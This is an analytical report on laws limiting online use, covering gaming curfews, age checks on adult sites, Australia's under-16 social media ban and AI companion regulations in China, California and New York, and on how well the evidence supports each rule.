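Companies lose money when a safeguard reduces use too much, so governments have sometimes set limits by law. These laws can succeed in three ways: people may use the targeted product less, use that kind of product less in total, or do more of whatever it had displaced. If a law keeps a 15-year-old off TikTok and he watches YouTube instead, it has succeeded only in the first way. If he gives up online video and spends the time alone with a game, it has succeeded in the first two ways but hasn't given him more time with friends. The third kind of success matters most for relationships, births and work, and researchers have hardly measured it.

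### Gaming curfews in South Korea and China

In November 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Publishers enforced the curfew through players' national identity numbers, so a child could get round it with a parent's number. The curfew did not cover most phone games. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Jiyun Choi and colleagues, 2018) used national surveys of teenagers and concluded that the curfew made practically no difference to how long they spent online. Some teenagers may have played less at night and watched videos instead.

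South Korea repealed the curfew from January 2022. By then many teenagers played mainly on their phones. Microsoft had also restricted Minecraft accounts in the country to adults rather than build a separate system to enforce the midnight curfew, so children could not play even during the day. Parents can still ask publishers to limit their child's hours.

China's limits were much stricter. From November 2019, people under 18 could play online games for up to 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, but not between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested this rule in *No Evidence That Chinese Playtime Mandates Reduced Heavy Gaming*. They analyzed about 7 billion hours of play and defined heavy gaming as more than four hours a day, six days a week. After the rule took effect, an account was 14% more likely to show heavy gaming in a given week than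 before.

The records didn't include players' ages, so the result covers adults as well as minors. If minors made up 10% of heavy players and the rule stopped all of them, heavy gaming among adults would have had to rise by about 27% to produce the overall increase. That seems unlikely within a few months, but the overall figure could easily hide a smaller effect on minors. The data also cover 2.4 billion player profiles, more than China's population, so many people must have had more than one. Someone who split a long evening between three games might not have counted as a heavy player in any of them.

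In September 2021, China cut minors' gaming allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China that month, down from 6.4% a year earlier. But Tencent could count only the players it knew to be minors, so a boy using his grandmother's account would be counted as an adult. The figures therefore show that the rule reduced play on minors' own accounts, but not how much less minors played in total. Neither source shows what minors did with any time they gained.

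### Age checks on adult sites

Louisiana began requiring age checks on pornography sites in January 2023, and 24 other American states followed. Most of these laws apply to sites where at least a third of the content is pornographic. The sites must check a government ID or use a comparable method, and asking visitors to tick a box isn't enough.

Pornhub, the largest site, responded in most of these states by blocking everyone, including adults. Its biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Studies of these laws therefore mostly measure what happens when one popular site blocks access and its competitors stay open.

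*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in states with and without such laws. Three months after a law took effect, searches were down 51% for the largest complying site, up 48.1% for the largest non-complying site, and up 23.6% for virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN hides a user's location, so a Texan can visit Pornhub as if from California.

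The first two percentages would nearly cancel out only if people had searched for both sites equally often before the law. Google also uses people's internet connections to estimate where they are. Once a Texan turns on a VPN, Google no longer counts his searches for Pornhub as Texan, which makes the fall in Texas look larger than it is.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided this problem by using browsing records from about 555,000 phones and computers whose owners had agreed to let the research company Comscore track them. Comscore knew which part of the country each device was in, even if its owner used a VPN. The researchers compared devices in states where Pornhub had closed with devices in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after.

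In the second month after a closure, time on Pornhub fell 54%, but time on all adult sites fell only 8%. The researchers also worked out where the time went among the 25 most used sites.

| What happened to every 100 hours spent on the top 25 sites before the closure | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | about 50 |
| Stayed on sites that restricted access, probably through VPNs | about 30 |
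| Moved from complying sites to non-complying ones | about 10 |
| No longer spent on these sites | about 10 |

The 30 hours are partly an inference, because the records don't show directly whether someone was using a VPN. Some people may have only seen Pornhub's closure notice. But those visits should have dwindled as people learned about the closure, and the remaining time spent on Pornhub stayed fairly steady.

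The laws therefore had a large effect on the targeted site and a small one on pornography use overall. For displacement, the amount of time matters more than the percentage. The 8% fall was half a minute per device per week, or roughly a minute and a half for the about one third of devices that visited an adult site. These figures are probably too low, because Comscore couldn't track private browsing and most of the devices were desktop computers, while people mostly watch pornography on phones. Even a fall several times as large would leave little extra time for socializing. If pornography displaces partners by providing sexual satisfaction, a small fall in minutes could matter more, but the study didn't measure sex, dating or marriage.

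The study also can't show whether the laws worked on children, since every panel member was an adult. Brown and colleagues found conflicting indirect evidence. People aged 18 to 24 cut their use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of the younger group used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers would get round the laws too. But use fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without.

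### What people do when asked for ID

A stricter age check may stop more children, but it also turns away more adults. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues measured this with a fake verification service called AgeGuardian. They told 1,635 people that they had to prove their age before watching clips from R-rated films, and randomly assigned each person a verification method. AgeGuardian only appeared to upload IDs and photographs, which never left people's devices.

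| Method | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Estimating age from an email address | 86% |
| Estimating age from a face scan | 51% |
| Government ID | 23–27% |
| Government ID with a check that the person is really there | 18% |

The range for government ID covers three versions of the same check. One came with no reassurance, one with a promise to use the data only to verify age, and one with an added promise to delete the data afterwards. The promises made no significant difference.

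More people might complete the age check on a site they knew and wanted to use, because participants here had little reason to trust AgeGuardian and didn't need the film clips. Fewer might complete it on a real adult site, because they could find another site without an age check in seconds. Either way, a law that requires ID can effectively ban many adults from content they are legally entitled to see. A tick box avoids this problem but does nothing to stop a 13-year-old.

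### Australia's minimum age for social media

In December 2025, Australia became the first country to require large social media platforms to keep people under 16 from having accounts. If a group's social life tips online, as in Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model, one teenager quitting alone may not be enough to reverse the shift. A rule for the whole age group might reverse it, but only if most of the group leaves the platforms.

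Three months after Australia's under-16 social media ban began, more than eight in ten Australian teenagers were still using social media, according to a study by the country's internet regulator reported in Tuoi Tre News' *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban* (2026). The regulator blamed the platforms for failing to check ages effectively. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) adds that the share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%, with significant falls on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok.

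If both figures cover the same children, about four in ten were using social media without an account of their own. Some may have used a parent's account, and others may have watched YouTube without logging in, which the law allows. Accounts fell by nearly a fifth, but that is a poor measure of how much less time children spent on the platforms.

Other evaluations are similarly discouraging. One of the first, described in CP24's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026), found little change in teenagers' scrolling habits. Moon (2026), in *Australia's social media ban may not be that effective, study finds*, attributes the weak effect to checks that let users declare their own age. In a market research survey reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), 78% of under-16s still had access after six months, and some had moved to services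 such as Discord and YouTube Kids. Only 31% had ever had their face scanned to estimate their age, and nearly half of those said they had passed as over 16, so scans had correctly identified only about one in six of the children surveyed as too young.

These results show what happens when platforms enforce a minimum age weakly, not that a minimum age can't work. It is also too early to detect a benefit for children who are now nine and may never open an account. The ban hasn't yet tested the idea of a social tipping point either, because most classmates are still online and a 14-year-old who obeys the law is in much the same position as someone who quits alone.

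One worry was that teenagers shut out of social media would turn to chatbots instead. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots. This is only slightly reassuring, because few teenagers left social media and needed a replacement.

### Companion laws in China, California and New York

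China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services are the most detailed rules on AI companions. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they offer such interaction. The table compares the measures with California's Senate Bill 243 and New York's companion law.

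| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | July 2026 | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Notice that the companion is AI | To all users | To known minors, and to anyone who could reasonably be misled | To all users, at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) |
| Reminder during long use | Every two hours, about time spent | Every three hours for known minors, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Every three hours, that the companion isn't human |
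| Extra rules for minors | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other companions under 14 | Measures against sexually explicit content | None |
| When a user may be suicidal | Offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer the user to crisis services | Refer the user to crisis services |
| Emotional dependence | Companies may not induce it | No rule | No rule |
| Main penalties | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and orders to stop the service | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Fines of up to $15,000 a day |

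The China column follows the full text as translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes the same articles in English, but describes the two-hour reminder as applying only to users who show signs of dependence, while the full text applies it to all users.

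Several of China's provisions are about displacement itself. Article 8 forbids companies to flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Article 10 forbids companies to make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Under Article 19, a companion must stop when the user asks to leave and may not prolong the conversation. California's bill originally included a rule against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but legislators removed it before the bill passed.

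The final Chinese measures are milder than the draft described in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a private conversation could make things worse. The draft also required users' consent before a company trained a model on any of their conversations, while the final version requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information.

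Singer and Sheehan contrast China's detailed instructions, which regulators enforce, with California's reliance on lawsuits. China's maximum fine would have little effect on a company the size of ByteDance, which owns the chatbot Doubao, but an order to close a service would affect it much more.

The sources describe two federal measures: a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, opened in September 2025, into chatbots' effects on children, and a bill from Senator Josh Hawley. Neither itself limits AI companions.

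The European Union regulates AI companions through its general AI Act. Since February 2025, the act has banned AI that manipulates people, or exploits weaknesses such as those due to age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, it has also required companies to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. European privacy law also applies. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner, Luka, €5 million, partly because the app had no effective age check.

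### Births as a motive for China's rules

None of the 32 articles in China's measures on AI companions mentions births or marriage, although news reports have often presented the measures as a way to raise the birth rate. Article 1 gives their purposes as the healthy development of these services, national security, the public interest and people's legal rights. An official of the Cyberspace Administration, the main regulator, gave similar aims, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua on the day the rules took effect, explained them as a response to emotional dependence.

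The link to births comes mainly from foreign journalism. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Dupré, 2026) calls the falling birth rate a core motive for the crackdown, citing The Wall Street Journal and The Economist. *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) makes the same connection. Dupré quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at an American think tank and asks whether a hypothetical 15 million Chinese women might one day have a chatbot for a partner and therefore no children.

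Slashdot's *Chinese Government Fears AI Might Replace Human Intimacy* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Guardian, attributes worries about marriage to Chinese officials. They may well have this motive without writing it into law. But the strictest rule bans virtual partners only for people under 18, and the legal age of marriage in China is 20 for women and 22 for men. The ban could raise births only if teenage habits carried over into adulthood. For adults, the measures allow AI romance and add notices, reminders and an easier way to leave.

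Xinhua also cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. This figure doesn't show how many of them talked to people less, or whether they had felt differently before they used AI.

### How well the evidence supports each rule

The rule against obstructing a user's exit has the clearest justification. Article 19 forbids the kind of manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found, and users lose nothing of value without them. But the rule won't save users much time, because those replies delayed people only briefly.

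Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of sycophantic chatbots gives some support for limiting flattery, but a workable rule is hard to write. A regulator would have to decide how much agreement is too much and whether it harmed a user's friendships. Article 10 looks easier to satisfy because it concerns a company's goals, and a company could sincerely aim to comfort lonely people and still reduce the time they spend with friends.

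It may be hard to tell which conversations the Chinese measures cover. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing that would count a conversation as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system detects the user's emotions, it adjusts its replies to them, and it writes in a consistently empathetic style. A general-purpose assistant could meet this test when a user moves from asking about a spreadsheet to describing a divorce. The definition matters because most of the social users Sahandi and Banks surveyed had chosen such an assistant as their companion.

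The rules that all three jurisdictions share have the weakest support. Notices give most companion users no new information, and reminders have worked poorly in other media. The reminder thresholds of two and three hours are higher than Character.AI's one hour, so few conversations are likely to reach them. Notices may still help someone who is confused about what they are talking to, and they barely inconvenience other users.

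No trial has tested whether teenagers spend more time with people when they are denied virtual partners. The evidence from adult sites and Australia suggests that some teenagers will evade the ban, particularly if they can ask a general-purpose chatbot to play the same role. The rules on suicide address a different and more urgent danger, so evidence about displacement is a poor basis for judging them.

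### Privacy, adult choice and isolated users

Laws that protect users from AI companions may require companies to learn more about those users. In China, companies must collect a user's age and, where necessary, contact details for a guardian or emergency contact. They must also watch for signs of dependence and extreme emotion, which in practice means analyzing some very private conversations. Article 16 of the Chinese rules reduces the privacy risk by letting users delete their chat records and generally forbidding companies to share them without consent.

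California avoids some of this monitoring by applying its rules for minors only when a company knows that a user is a minor, but this gives companies a reason not to find out.

One alternative is for a phone to verify its owner's age once and share only that fact with websites. Pornhub's parent company favours this approach. Brown and colleagues think it could reduce the use of VPNs to get round the laws, but point out that people could still move to sites that ignore the signal. Fewer companies would also handle people's IDs, although a child could still borrow an adult's phone.

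A more basic objection is that adults should be free to choose their own entertainment and company. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check law for adult sites because of the state's interest in protecting children. But a law aimed at children can affect adults far more than its wording requires. Pornhub blocked adults in some states, though no state ordered it to. China's measures don't forbid adults to have virtual partners either, but Xinhua reports that the companies behind three major Chinese chatbots, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced shortly before the rules took effect that they would suspend their AI agent features. The companies may have found this simpler than checking users' ages and monitoring their emotions.

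Some users lost a companion they relied on as a result. *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026) describes a woman from Tianjin who had spent two years with an "AI husband" on Doubao, telling it the small details of her day. Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) reports many complaints on social media. As with Replika and GPT-4o, the complaints show that some people were badly hurt but not how many.

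Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should also support people who turn to AI for comfort. Folk and Dunn's evidence of compensation gives this argument some support, because removing a companion doesn't cure the loneliness that led someone to use it. Article 6 of the measures does encourage the use of companions in caring for older people. But when a service closes, Article 20 requires only notice, with no minimum period and no help in finding other company.

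Researchers could also use the closures to measure what earlier evaluations missed. Several major chatbots withdrew features at around the same time, for reasons unrelated to any one user's life. Researchers could compare adults who lost a companion with similar adults whose companions stayed online, and ask both groups how often they had seen friends or gone on a date since. These users had chosen a companion for themselves, and some had kept one for years. Researchers would need to follow them for at least a year, because answers from the first few weeks would mostly reflect grief.
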